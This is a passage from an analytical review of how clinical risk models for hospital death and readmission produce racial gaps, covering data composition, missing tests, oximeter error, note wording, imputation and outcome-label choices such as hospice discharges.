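- **Bias** is the error that arises when the typical prediction of these models differs from the best possible one. A model might assume that risk rises steadily with body temperature, when very low temperatures are dangerous too. It will then do worse in a group with more very cold patients. The remedy is a better model, usually a more flexible one.
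- **Variance** is the error that arises because the models differ from one another, depending on which patients happened to be in the sample. It tends to be larger for a group with few patients in the training data. The remedy is more patients, especially from that group.
- **Noise** is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available variables. If home circumstances affect readmission more in one group and the record doesn't mention them, that group will have more noise. The remedy is more variables.

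The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts, so it can be written as

gap = |(noise₁ − noise₂) + (bias₁ − bias₂) + (variance₁ − variance₂)|

If the noise differs between groups, developers can close the gap only by finding more information or by making predictions worse than they need to be for at least one group. Chen and colleagues consider it unethical to make clinical predictions less accurate on purpose, so they recommend investing in data first.

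Bias, variance and noise are hard to measure separately. One approach is to train the model on increasing numbers of patients and plot the error in each group. Variance shrinks as the number of patients grows, so if the gap shrinks too, it is probably due at least partly to variance. When Chen and colleagues predicted income from census data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the difference in FNR between men and women by 40%. The error that remains when the curve flattens is a mixture of bias and noise, which the curve alone can't separate.

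Their hospital experiment used the notes of 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III who spent more than 48 hours in intensive care. A logistic regression predicted death in hospital from the 10,000 most common words in notes from the first 48 hours. Its AUROC was 0.81. The researchers also used software to sort the notes into 50 topics and compared error rates within each one. These are the results for two of the topics with the widest differences:

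| Group | Patients | Died in hospital | Error rate, cancer topic | Error rate, artery topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 21.6% | 5.4% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 25.4% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 12.3% | 3.8% |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 30.2% | 20.4% |
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 18.5% | 10.0% |

(The paper describes the artery topic as cardiac, but its most typical words include "carotid", "aneurysm" and "clip", which suggest patients with diseased arteries in the neck or brain.)

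Across all patients, overall error differed significantly between groups (p < 0.001). It was highest for patients classed as "Other" and lowest for Hispanic patients. White patients were 71% of the total but did not have the lowest error, so a group's size in the training data did not determine how well the model worked for it.

Death rates probably explain part of this result, as in other audits that counted all errors together, because the groups with the highest and lowest error also had the highest and lowest death rates. But death rates can't explain why the error differed so much between Black and Hispanic patients, who died about equally often. When the researchers measured false negatives and false positives separately, most of the groups' confidence intervals overlapped. The exception was Asian patients, who had a high false positive rate and a low false negative rate.

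Error fell in every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps narrowed, which suggests that variance contributed to them. More training data did not seem to help for cancer patients. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend adding variables for these patients, such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history. Extra variables may help, but the researchers did not estimate noise in the hospital data, and a more flexible model might have helped too.

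The differences within topics could also have causes other than a flaw in the model. The researchers picked out the topics with the widest spread from a set of 50, and a wide spread can arise by chance when a group has few patients. Only 583 patients were Asian, and probably few of them had cancer. The paper also gives no death rates by group within each topic, and different death rates could explain why Black patients had more errors than White patients in the cancer topic and fewer in the artery topic.

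### Which patterns point to a fault

Together, these results suggest how to read an audit:

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Patients with the same score have different outcomes in two groups | The model misjudges risk in at least one group, unless biased selection or recording created the difference |
| FNR is lower and FPR is higher in the group with the higher base rate, with similar calibration | A correct score could produce the same gap |
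| AUROC differs, but each group's figure is close to its model-based benchmark | Case mix |
| AUROC is well below the benchmark in one group | The model fits that group poorly |
| Error rates are equal although base rates differ | The probabilities may be wrong in one or both groups |

The first pattern appears in most of the SOFA audits and in the results for HOSPITAL in Florida. The Penn model of death within six months is closer to the second, because its error rates differed by race without a consistent difference in calibration.

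A finding of no gap is harder to interpret. Roy and colleagues point out that even when the groups are large enough to reveal a gap, the auditors may have examined the wrong features.

A model can be flawed even if patients with the same score have similar outcomes across groups, since a model that gave every patient the average risk for their group would meet that standard. To find this kind of flaw, researchers have to try to build a better model, with more patients from the group, more variables or a more flexible design. If predictions for the group improve, at least some of the original model's errors were avoidable.

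## How do patient records produce gaps?

Patient records differ by race in ways that could distort a model's predictions, but few studies have checked whether they do so for death, readmission or long stays. The most direct tests examined the wording of clinical notes and the methods researchers use to fill in missing values. In both tests, changing the data altered the gap between Black patients and others in predictions of death. However, both used data from the same Boston hospital and probably included only a few dozen deaths among Black patients. Several of the proposed causes would make a model understate Black patients' risk, so they can't explain why intensive-care severity scores overstate it.

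### Few minority patients in the development data

A model may fit a small group poorly because the group has too few patients to learn from, which is the variance problem described earlier. The eICU analysis in *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* used 67 predictors, but each minority group had only a few dozen deaths. A model fitted to one of those groups alone would largely fit chance patterns.

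Even a model developed on many patients can misestimate risk under outcome shift, when patients with the same measurements have different risks in different groups. Suppose that patients with a certain set of measurements die 10% of the time if they are White and 8% of the time if they are Black, and that the model does not use race. If 90% of the development patients are White and 10% are Black, the model will predict 9.8%, which is 1.8 percentage points too high for Black patients. With equal numbers of each, it will predict 9%, which is one point too high for Black patients and one point too low for White patients. Adding Black patients to the development data reduces the error for them, but removing it requires information that accounts for the difference in risk.

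Sarkar and colleagues suggest that more diverse development data would help reduce bias in scores such as APACHE IVa and OASIS, since about 70% of the patients used to develop both were White. But about 82% of the patients they tested the scores on were White, so the development data were not obviously less diverse. The 82% excludes patients with no recorded ethnicity, which may explain some of the difference. If 30% of the admissions used to develop OASIS were of patients not recorded as White, that is about 24,000 admissions, which should be ample for a score with only ten variables.

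Several recent experiments tested the effect of changing the make-up of the training data. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 patients from each of 12 eICU hospitals, then added up to 1,000 more from the same hospital or another one. Neither raising a racial group's share of the training data nor adding more patients from that group alone reliably made the model more accurate for that group. At one hospital, extra data from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for patients classed as "Other".

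These results are weak evidence that representation doesn't matter. Each test set had 400 patients, of whom perhaps 50 would be Black at a typical eICU hospital, so one more or one fewer correct prediction would change accuracy for Black patients by 2 percentage points. Patients added from another hospital also differ in more than race. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was higher in groups where the share of patients the model labelled positive was close to the share who had the outcome. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that labels 20% of a group positive when 10% have the outcome must be wrong for at least 10% of the group.

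Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, used simulated patients to separate the two problems. They drew 5,000 training patients from two groups and compared several ways of giving the smaller group more influence, such as copying its records or counting each of its patients more heavily. When the same measurements indicated the same risk in both groups, these methods only added noise, but when the risks differed, most improved the ranking of patients in the smaller group. In predictions of hospital death for real heart failure patients in Boston and at Stanford, the methods' effects depended on the type of model and on how closely the test patients resembled the training patients.

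In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) took a neural network trained on 17,883 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV and retrained its final layers on equal numbers of patients from 30 groups, defined by ethnicity, sex and insurance. The false positive rate fell from about 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and from 23% to 18% for Medicaid patients, while the model still identified roughly as many deaths. The larger improvement was for Medicare patients, who are not a minority in intensive care. If poor representation had caused the errors, one would expect the smallest groups to gain most.

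A group's size also doesn't predict which group a model performs worst for. The mortality model in *One Size Fits None* (2025) performed worse for Black patients, who were 9% of the data, than for Asian patients (2%) or Hispanic patients (3%). Röösli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested their Boston model at Stanford.

### Care that another hospital recorded

American patients often use several hospitals and clinics that do not share records. A model that counts past admissions or emergency visits will understate the risk of anyone who went elsewhere. LACE, for instance, adds a point for each emergency visit in the past six months, up to four. A patient who should score 11, with three of those points for emergency visits to another hospital, would score 8, below the usual threshold of 10, if the discharging hospital did not know about those visits.

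Patient records would create a racial gap if one group's records were less complete. In *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023) found less missing from Black and Hispanic patients' records in a Florida research network. The usual expectation is the opposite, since these patients tend to have poorer access to care. The researchers compared each patient's health records with insurance claims, which list visits wherever they took place. They measured continuity as the average of the share of outpatient visits and the share of hospital stays that appeared in the records. They classed continuity as high if this average was at least 20%, so even a "high" record could lack most of a patient's care.

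Under the broadest of the study's three definitions of diabetes, 39% of Hispanic patients and 35% of Black patients with the disease had high continuity, compared with 20% of White patients. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the network includes Medicaid claims. Insurance seems to explain part of the difference, since the gap between Black and White patients was smaller among those on Medicaid (42% and 33%).

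The researchers then trained models to predict a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, which is not a hospital outcome but does show how much continuity can matter:

| Continuity of training / test patients | AUROC | FPR, White | FPR, Black | FPR, Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | 0.90 | 3% | 8% | 17% |
| High / low | 0.57 | 25% | 49% | 70% |
| Low / high | 0.60 | 29% | 64% | 65% |
| Low / low | 0.80 | 8% | 21% | 12% |
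| All / all | 0.81 | 7% | 19% | 17% |

A model trained on patients with fuller records predicted little better than chance for patients with sparse ones, and a model trained on sparse records did nearly as badly for patients with fuller ones. The racial gaps in false positives also became much wider. This is a risk for hospitals because developers often exclude patients with incomplete records, then apply the model to everyone.

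The racial gaps are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues report that false positive rates were consistently higher for Black and Hispanic patients, but this holds only under the broadest definition of diabetes. When they also required a prescription, the model trained and tested on all patients had a false positive rate of 5% for Black patients and 9% for White patients. When they required a laboratory result instead, the rates were 1% and 6%. Differing base rates may also contribute to the gaps. The researchers matched patients with and without diabetes by age, sex and continuity but not by race, and leaving race out of one model cut its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.70. The racial mix therefore probably differed a good deal between the patients with diabetes and those without.

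### Tests that nobody ordered

Doctors order a given test for only some patients, and many scores treat a missing result as normal. In the SOFA score, a moderately raised level of bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, adds 2 points, but a patient whose bilirubin nobody measured usually gets none. If doctors test Black patients less often than equally ill White patients, Black patients will more often miss points they should have received, and the score will understate their risk.

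A machine-learning model can learn to treat missing test results as a sign of good health, even without being given a rule to do so. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) points out that patients with fewer recorded results may be healthier, because staff monitor critically ill patients more closely. Such a model will lower the predicted risk of every untested patient, including those whom a doctor should have tested.

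The best evidence on testing by race comes from emergency departments. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, studied 878,134 visits by Black and White adults to the University of Michigan's hospital and to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired Black and White patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and the same urgency rating from the triage nurse:

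| Test | Boston, White / Black | Boston, difference | Michigan, difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% / 61.3% | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% / 61.7% | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% / 9.5% | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin | 17.2% / 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The gap in blood count testing in Boston was 9.1 percentage points before matching, so age, sex, complaint and urgency accounted for most of it. The remaining differences are small, but they are similar at two hospitals and very unlikely to be due to chance. Not all of these differences disadvantage Black patients. White patients were tested less often for troponin, a marker of heart damage, so treating a missing result as normal would tend to understate their risk. The study can't show whether doctors tested one group too little or the other too much.

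Differences of this size would probably have little effect on predictions of death. Suppose that 2 in every 100 Black patients miss a test that similar White patients would get. If half of the missing results would have been abnormal, and each would have raised the patient's predicted risk of death by 10 percentage points, the average prediction for Black patients would be too low by 0.1 percentage points. After correction, APACHE IVa's predictions for Black patients were too high by about ten times that amount.

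Unequal testing can do more harm when a test result determines the outcome that a model learns to predict. Many sepsis models, for example, count patients as not having sepsis if nobody ordered the tests needed to diagnose it. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) worked out when this produces a gap between groups. They distinguish a difference in overall testing rates from undertesting, in which patients in one group are less likely to be tested than patients at the same risk in the other. Two groups can have the same overall testing rate even if doctors test too few high-risk patients and too many low-risk patients in one group.

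Undertesting can produce a gap when doctors undertest the group at higher risk, because that group has most of the cases to miss. In the researchers' simulations, the difference in AUROC grew as the high-risk group had fewer tests, but stayed at 0.01 or below when the low-risk group was undertested. A gap can also appear if an illness has different signs in the two groups and doctors look mainly for the signs typical of one. If the groups have the same mix of patients and the same risks, undertesting one of them creates no gap, because the model is equally wrong about both.

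These results cover ranking, not calibration. They also assume that the recorded variables perfectly separate patients with the illness from those without it, which is never true of hospital models. More importantly, hospitals can record deaths, readmissions and lengths of stay without laboratory tests. Undertesting can therefore affect predictions of these outcomes through the model's inputs, but not by causing a death to be recorded as a survival.

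### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Its readings are less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this largely to developers having relied on data from mostly White patients.

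Pulse oximeter errors can hide a dangerous shortage of oxygen. Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that when the oximeter read a reassuring 92–96%, a blood sample showed a true level below 88% in 11.7% of measurements for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, up from at least ten people in its 2013 guidance.

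The error matters most for scores that use the reading directly. The National Early Warning Score gives 3 points for an oxygen level of 91% or less and 1 point for 94–95%. A patient whose true level is 87% but whose oximeter shows 94% gets 1 point instead of 3 and looks less ill than they are.

The effect on SOFA is less direct. Its lung component divides the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. When there is no blood sample, analysts sometimes estimate the pressure from an oximeter reading. For a patient on a ventilator breathing 30% oxygen, a true oxygen saturation of 87% gives a ratio of about 180 and 3 points, while an oximeter reading of 94% gives a ratio of about 240 and 2 points.

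Most of the large studies found that Black patients die less often than White patients with the same SOFA score. Oximeter errors would have the opposite effect, so they are unlikely to be the main source of SOFA's racial gap. Miller and colleagues still found the gap when they relied on arterial blood measurements. Oximeters also cannot explain the gap in OASIS, which does not use oxygen levels.

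### The wording of clinical notes

Some models use doctors' and nurses' notes, which can include judgements such as "noncompliant" or "combative". If staff use such words more often for Black patients, a model might learn to make different predictions for those patients even when race isn't one of its inputs.

In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched about 567,000 notes on intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III for 33 words and phrases that earlier research had identified as stigmatising. At least one appeared in 24.2% of notes about Black patients and 22.4% of notes about White patients. However, the list includes words that staff often use neutrally, such as "compliant", "adherent" and "narcotics".

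The researchers trained a neural network to predict death in hospital, first with the original notes and then with the listed words removed. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual cases that the model finds). These are the results for notes from the first 24 hours:

| Training notes | F1, White / Black | Precision, White / Black | Recall, White / Black |
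|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1 / 61.1 | 67.1 / 61.6 | 62.3 / 60.8 |
| Listed words removed | 63.8 / 63.7 | 70.7 / 67.3 | 60.9 / 61.6 |

The gap in F1 almost vanished, mostly because the model improved for Black patients. This is unusually direct evidence that something in the record affects a racial gap in predictions of death, but it may not be strong. With notes from the whole stay, the gap started at only 0.7 points. About 7% of the notes concerned Black patients, so if the researchers held back a fifth of the data for testing, the test set would have included only about 45 Black patients who died. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the gap.

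Liu and colleagues also ran a swap test, adding a sentence about the patient's race to every note in the test data. The model identified 46.3% of deaths from the original notes, 46.0% when the sentence described the patient as Caucasian, and 40.6% when it described the patient as African American. Adding a history of drug abuse lowered the figures to 41.4% for Caucasian and 36.6% for African American. The model predicted lower risk for patients described as Black, but as with other swap tests, this doesn't prove that it understated their actual risk, particularly since Black patients in MIMIC-III did die somewhat less often than White patients.

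Some of the words may also reflect the patient's condition. A patient has to be awake to be combative or to refuse treatment, and patients who are awake are more likely to survive. When the researchers deleted the listed words only from the test notes, the model identified 58.3% of deaths instead of 57.3%, but its precision fell slightly. Lowering the model's cut-off for predicting death would have had much the same effect.

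### Filling in missing values

Most statistical models can't use a record with gaps, so developers replace each missing value with an estimate, a step called imputation. The simplest estimate is the average result of all patients who had the test. Whether using a group's own average is fairer to that group, as many researchers expect, depends on why the values are missing.

Suppose a laboratory value averages 20 among all tested patients and 30 among tested Black patients, because doctors at this hospital test Black patients only when they look very ill. The untested Black patients are healthier, and their true average is 15. Filling in their missing values with the overall average of 20 makes them look slightly too ill, and using the tested Black patients' average of 30 makes them look far too ill. If doctors were instead overlooking Black patients with high values, the tested Black patients'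 average could be the better choice. The available data would not show which was happening, because nobody knows the missing values.

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues proved this ambiguity mathematically in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022), then tested its effects. In simulations with 100,000 patients in one group and 1,000 in the other, the two kinds of average gave similar AUROCs overall. But when doctors tested only half of the smaller group, the choice of average changed that group's AUROC by more than 0.1. No method was best under every pattern of missing data.

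The researchers also predicted death within a week for 36,296 adults in MIMIC-III, using 67 laboratory tests from the first day in intensive care. Black patients had on average about 0.5 fewer test orders than other patients, but a similar number of different tests. The researchers assumed the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients at highest predicted risk, and counted the patients who died without qualifying for it.

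When missing values were replaced with the average for all patients, the model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among others, but when they were replaced with separate averages for Black and non-Black patients, it missed a larger share. The overall AUROC was nearly the same with both methods (0.745 and 0.744), so a developer who looked only at overall performance would have had no reason to prefer either or to notice that the choice reversed the racial gap.

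The reversal may depend on very few people. The test set had about 3,600 patients, including perhaps 330 Black patients. Even if 11% of them died, there would be only about 36 deaths, so classifying one of those patients differently would change the false negative rate by nearly 3 percentage points. The result is better evidence that an audit's conclusion can easily change than that one method generally favours Black patients.

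Developers can also give the model a record of which values are missing. In Jeanselme and colleagues' data, adding this information to a more elaborate form of imputation raised the overall AUROC from 0.736 to 0.785. A version that also accounted for ethnicity had the smallest AUROC gap between Black and other patients of all the methods tested, but the equivalent version for insurance had the largest gap between publicly and privately insured patients. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* found that flagging missing values generally worked best for predicting bloodstream infections, but warns that the approach relies on doctors' testing habits staying the same.

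### Errors in opposite directions

Patients look healthier than they are when missing tests are treated as normal, oximeter readings are too high, or a hospital doesn't know about past admissions. If these problems affect Black patients more, a model should predict too few deaths or readmissions among them. The severity scores instead predict too many deaths among Black patients, and a higher usual level of creatinine in these patients would explain that better.

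Kumar and Rose describe another example of this pattern, a heart failure equation still in use that was developed with data from about 40,000 patients treated between 2005 and 2007. It assigns a Black patient a lower risk of dying in hospital than an otherwise identical patient of another race. Black patients in those data must therefore have died less often than patients of other races with similar recorded characteristics.

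Incomplete records could more plausibly explain errors in readmission scores, which seem to understate Black patients' risk. But they are unlikely to be the main reason in Florida, where the HOSPITAL score understated that risk even though the database links each patient's stays across the state's hospitals. They could matter more for the Cleveland Clinic's score if it draws only on the Clinic's own records of past admissions.

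Errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel out. Suppose that 8% of a hospital's Black patients die, that their creatinine levels raise the average prediction by 2 percentage points, and that faulty oximeter readings lower it by 1 point. The model then predicts 9%, and an audit finds an error of 1 point. If the hospital replaced its oximeters and changed nothing else, the patients would get better care, but the model's error would rise to 2 points.

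## How do the outcomes chosen for training produce gaps?

A model can predict its recorded outcome accurately and still be wrong about one group if that outcome is only a proxy for what the hospital wants to know. Death in hospital, readmission and a long stay all depend partly on factors besides illness, such as where people go to die, whether they can get back to a hospital and how long they wait for a nursing-home place. Several of these factors differ by race in the United States. Few audits have measured how much this changes a model's apparent performance, and the effects are not all in the same direction.

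Label bias is error that arises when the recorded outcome differs from the need or risk of interest in ways that vary by group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case in health care, a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose primary care patients for a programme of extra support. The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses. The algorithm did not predict death, readmission or length of stay, so the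 size of its bias is weak evidence of the size of bias in models that do.

### Where patients die

Some dying patients leave hospital for hospice care, which offers comfort instead of a cure, often at home. Models that predict death in hospital are trained to count these patients as survivors.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Hospitalization Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined every hospital stay in traditional Medicare from January 2019 to February 2021. These are the rates before the pandemic, with the two outcomes added together in the last row:

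| Outcome of the stay | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 2.80% | 2.75% | 2.77% | 3.32% |
| Discharged to hospice | 3.19% | 2.55% | 2.54% | 2.47% |
| Either | 5.99% | 5.30% | 5.31% | 5.79% |

Black and White patients died in hospital about equally often, but White patients went to hospice more often. A model that predicted exactly the right number of hospital deaths in both groups would account for 52% of the deaths and hospice discharges among Black patients and 47% of those among White patients. (The rates are not adjusted for age, and the Black patients were seven years younger on average, so the table can't show whether equally ill patients had different chances of going to hospice.)

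The choice of outcome can reverse a comparison between groups. Among patients with COVID-19, 17.0% of Black patients and 16.6% of White patients died in hospital, but 20.7% of Black patients and 22.4% of White patients either died there or were discharged to hospice. Song and colleagues also found that, among patients without COVID-19, hospital mortality did not rise significantly more during the pandemic for Hispanic patients than for White patients. The difference became clear when they added hospice discharges or counted all deaths within 30 days.

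Most other studies also find that Black patients use hospice less. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Hospice Use and Hospitalizations at End-of-Life*, a 2022 study of 5,058 people who died with dementia, 50.5% of White people, 42.9% of Hispanic people and 38.2% of Black people had used hospice in their last 180 days. However, *Clinically informed machine learning elucidates the shape of hospice racial disparities* (2023) notes that the findings for cancer patients are contradictory. *State-Level Variability in Location of Death of Patients with End-Stage Liver Disease* (2025) found that in some states, but not all, Black and Hispanic patients died in inpatient facilities more often than White patients did. A model's label bias could therefore change when a hospital in another state adopts it.

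In an invented example, an audit compares groups D and E, which have 1,000 patients each. Patients in group E go to hospice more often. The model predicts death in hospital and is not given each patient's group.

| | Equal risk: D | Equal risk: E | Unequal risk: D | Unequal risk: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Of these, after leaving hospital | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
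| Of these, in hospital | 80 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Predicted hospital deaths | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| SMR, hospital deaths | 1.14 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All deaths ÷ predicted deaths | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

When the groups have equal risk, the model appears to understate risk in group D and overstate it in group E, judged by their standardized mortality ratios (SMRs), but this difference comes entirely from where people died. When group E is at higher risk, the model looks perfectly calibrated in both groups, and an auditor who counted only hospital deaths would miss that more people in group E died.

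In the Medicare data, White patients resemble group E. Counting only hospital deaths should therefore make a model appear to overstate White patients' risk compared with Black patients' risk. The audits of intensive-care severity scores found the reverse, so differences in hospice use can't explain their results. If anything, counting deaths after discharge would have made the scores' overstatement of Black patients' risk look larger.

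### Decisions to limit treatment

Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop or withhold treatment. If doctors and families make that decision more often for one group, more of its patients will die in hospital, even if the groups are equally ill.

*Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral* (2025) reports that doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 32.0% of White patients with severe brain injuries, compared with 16.3% of Hispanic patients and 14.3% of Black patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest in-hospital death rate, at 33%, compared with 43.1% for White patients. These figures are unadjusted, so differences in age or injury could account for part of the gap.

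Studies of other patients found differences in the same direction. Raymond-King, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Race and Ethnicity and Early Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Orders*, studied 93,843 people whose hearts had stopped in hospital. Doctors were less likely to enter an early order against further resuscitation for Black, Hispanic and Native American patients than for White patients. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (2023) found that, among patients who died in intensive care at one hospital, 74.1% of White patients had an order for comfort care only, compared with 65.7% of Black patients. This 8.4-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance.

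Patients' wishes may explain some of these gaps. *Factors Associated with Do Not Resuscitate Status and Palliative Care*, a 2024 analysis of a national sample, suggests that a history of racial injustice leads some patients to choose more aggressive treatment because they fear they would otherwise receive worse care. It also mentions religious beliefs and family preferences. All of these can affect whether a patient dies before discharge, though none measures how ill the patient is.

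The effect on a model depends on how many of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn would otherwise have left hospital alive, which nobody knows. If a quarter would have, withdrawing treatment would have added 8.0 percentage points to the death rate among the White patients with brain injuries and 3.6 points among the Black patients. A model trained on both groups without race as an input would then overstate Black patients' risk and understate White patients', even if their injuries were identical.

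Most intensive-care patients have no such limits on treatment, so the effect should be smaller for them. In Miller and colleagues' eICU data, such limits were about four percentage points more common among White patients than among Black patients. Under the same assumption, that would change the death rate by about one percentage point. An error of about that size would remain in APACHE IVa's predictions for Black patients after a general correction, so limits on treatment could matter a good deal for that score, though Sarkar and colleagues did not check this. For SOFA, as described earlier, such limits did not account for the racial difference.

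### Death within 30 days

One alternative is to count a discharge to hospice as a death. Because hospice use differs by race, *Patient and Hospital Factors Associated With Differences in Mortality Rates*, a 2021 study of Medicare patients with COVID-19, used this combined outcome to better approximate death anywhere within 30 days. But some hospice patients live for months, so the combined outcome will overstate deaths in a group that enters hospice earlier in an illness.

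Counting actual deaths within 30 days of admission avoids that problem, but a hospital's own records often end at discharge. Finding later deaths requires linking those records to death certificates or insurance files, and the matching could fail more often for some groups than for others.

Treatment decisions also affect whether a patient dies within 30 days. A patient whose family asks doctors to continue treatment may die in the hospital on day 35 instead of day 5, which counts as an in-hospital death but not as a death within 30 days. If Black patients more often receive prolonged treatment, a 30-day limit would leave out more of their deaths.

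The few results for broader outcomes than hospital death don't suggest that the severity scores' errors come from differences in where patients die. Hermsen and colleagues' formula, which counts transfers to hospice, and the MIMIC-IV model of death within 30 days both appear to overstate Black patients' risk, though the Penn model of death within six months has no consistent racial gap in calibration. Because these studies used different models and patients, a cleaner test would apply one score to one set of patients and calculate its SMR by race for hospital deaths, for deaths or hospice discharges, and for all deaths within 30 days.

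### What counts as a readmission

A readmission label is further from illness than a death label, because it requires the patient to survive, go back, and get a bed in a hospital whose records the researchers can see. These are the labels that a database covering one state would give to different patients:

| What happens | Label |
|---|---|
| The patient dies during the first stay or leaves against medical advice | Usually excluded |
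| A hospital in the same state admits the patient with pneumonia two weeks later | Readmitted |
| A hospital in another state admits the patient with pneumonia | Not readmitted |
| An emergency department treats the patient and sends them home | Not readmitted |
| The patient needs hospital care but stays at home | Not readmitted |
| The patient dies at home | Not readmitted |
| The patient returns for a scheduled operation | Not readmitted, if the label covers only unplanned returns |

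When a model predicts readmission alone, a patient who dies at home gets the same label as one who recovers fully. Statisticians call death a competing event because it prevents readmission. The LACE index avoids this problem in principle by predicting death or unplanned readmission, but the problem returns if an auditor tests the index against readmission alone.

Deaths that prevent readmission probably explain little of the difference in readmission rates between Black and White patients. In the Medicare data, the share of patients discharged to hospice was 0.64 percentage points higher for White patients than for Black patients. If 30% of those extra patients had been readmitted instead, White patients' readmission rate would have been about 0.2 points higher. The readmission gap was 1.6 points in Maryland and 3.2 points in Florida.

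Care near the end of life can also add to readmissions. Ornstein, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Racial Disparities in Hospice Use and End-of-Life Treatment Intensity*, studied 1,212 people who had died and found that Black people were more likely than White people to have had several hospital stays in their last six months. Some of those stays would count as readmissions. A model that predicts readmissions may flag dying people who don't have hospice care, and they may need different help from patients who have trouble with a new prescription.

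The databases Wang and colleagues used miss returns to hospitals in other states. Many other audits miss even more returns, and some count only those to a single hospital.

Suppose 15% of patients in each of two groups are readmitted to any hospital within 30 days. If 90% of the readmitted patients in one group return to the original hospital, but only 70% in the other do, that hospital will record readmission rates of 13.5% and 10.5%. A model trained on its records could wrongly predict a lower risk for the second group. Wang and colleagues think that missing records are more likely to affect disadvantaged patients, whose care is often split between several providers. That is plausible, but in the Florida research network described in the previous section, Black patients' records were more complete than White patients'.

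Wang and colleagues separated planned from unplanned readmissions with CMS's rule, which classifies each readmission by its diagnoses and procedures. Broadly, a return for an acute illness counts as unplanned and one for routine treatment as planned. The label therefore depends on how hospitals record diagnoses, and hospitals differ in how many they record. In Maryland, White patients had an average of 15.5 recorded diagnoses per stay and Black patients 14.6, although Black patients scored higher on an index of serious chronic illness (0.59 against 0.50). Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the classification may reflect the health system's biases. The difference in recorded diagnoses probably has little effect on the label, since the rule depends more on the reason for a stay than on the number of other diagnoses. It could have a larger effect on models that use those diagnoses as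 inputs.

Developers also need a rule for patients transferred between hospitals. Under Medicare's rule, described by Lloren, Liu and colleagues (2019) in *Measuring hospital‐specific disparities by dual eligibility and race to reduce health inequities*, a readmission counts against the hospital that finally sends the patient home or to another non-acute setting. A developer who uses only one hospital's records and ignores transfers may treat a patient who moved to a larger hospital as someone who went home early and stayed well.

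Lloren and colleagues also found that after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, Black patients were readmitted more often than White patients at the same hospital, even after adjustment for age and recorded illness. The researchers suggest that hospitals may treat the groups differently or fail to provide services that some patients need, such as interpreters. Circumstances such as living alone may also raise the risk directly. Readmission therefore reflects illness, care and home life. This isn't necessarily a fault if a hospital wants to offer support after discharge, because patients who live alone may be the ones it wants to find.

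### False positives who may have needed care

Wang and colleagues suggest that some Black patients counted as false positives needed hospital care but did not get it, or got it in another state. Their main evidence is that Black patients were sicker on average, so one would expect many to need further care. If a hospital assumed the false positives were all errors and cut support for Black patients, it would be taking help from a sicker group.

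They also offer an explanation with the opposite implication. Black patients were more likely than White patients to be in major teaching hospitals (16.0% versus 10.2% in Florida), which may be better at preventing readmissions. If so, a false positive could be a patient who avoided readmission because of good care. As the earlier calculation showed, Black patients' higher readmission rate would also produce more false positives even if every patient who needed care got it.

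Whatever the cause of the false positives, the scores would understate Black patients' need by more than the recorded readmissions suggest if they had more unmet need than White patients. In Florida, for example, 32% of the Black patients whom LACE labelled high risk returned to hospital. If one in twenty of those who did not return had needed to, about 35% would have needed readmission.

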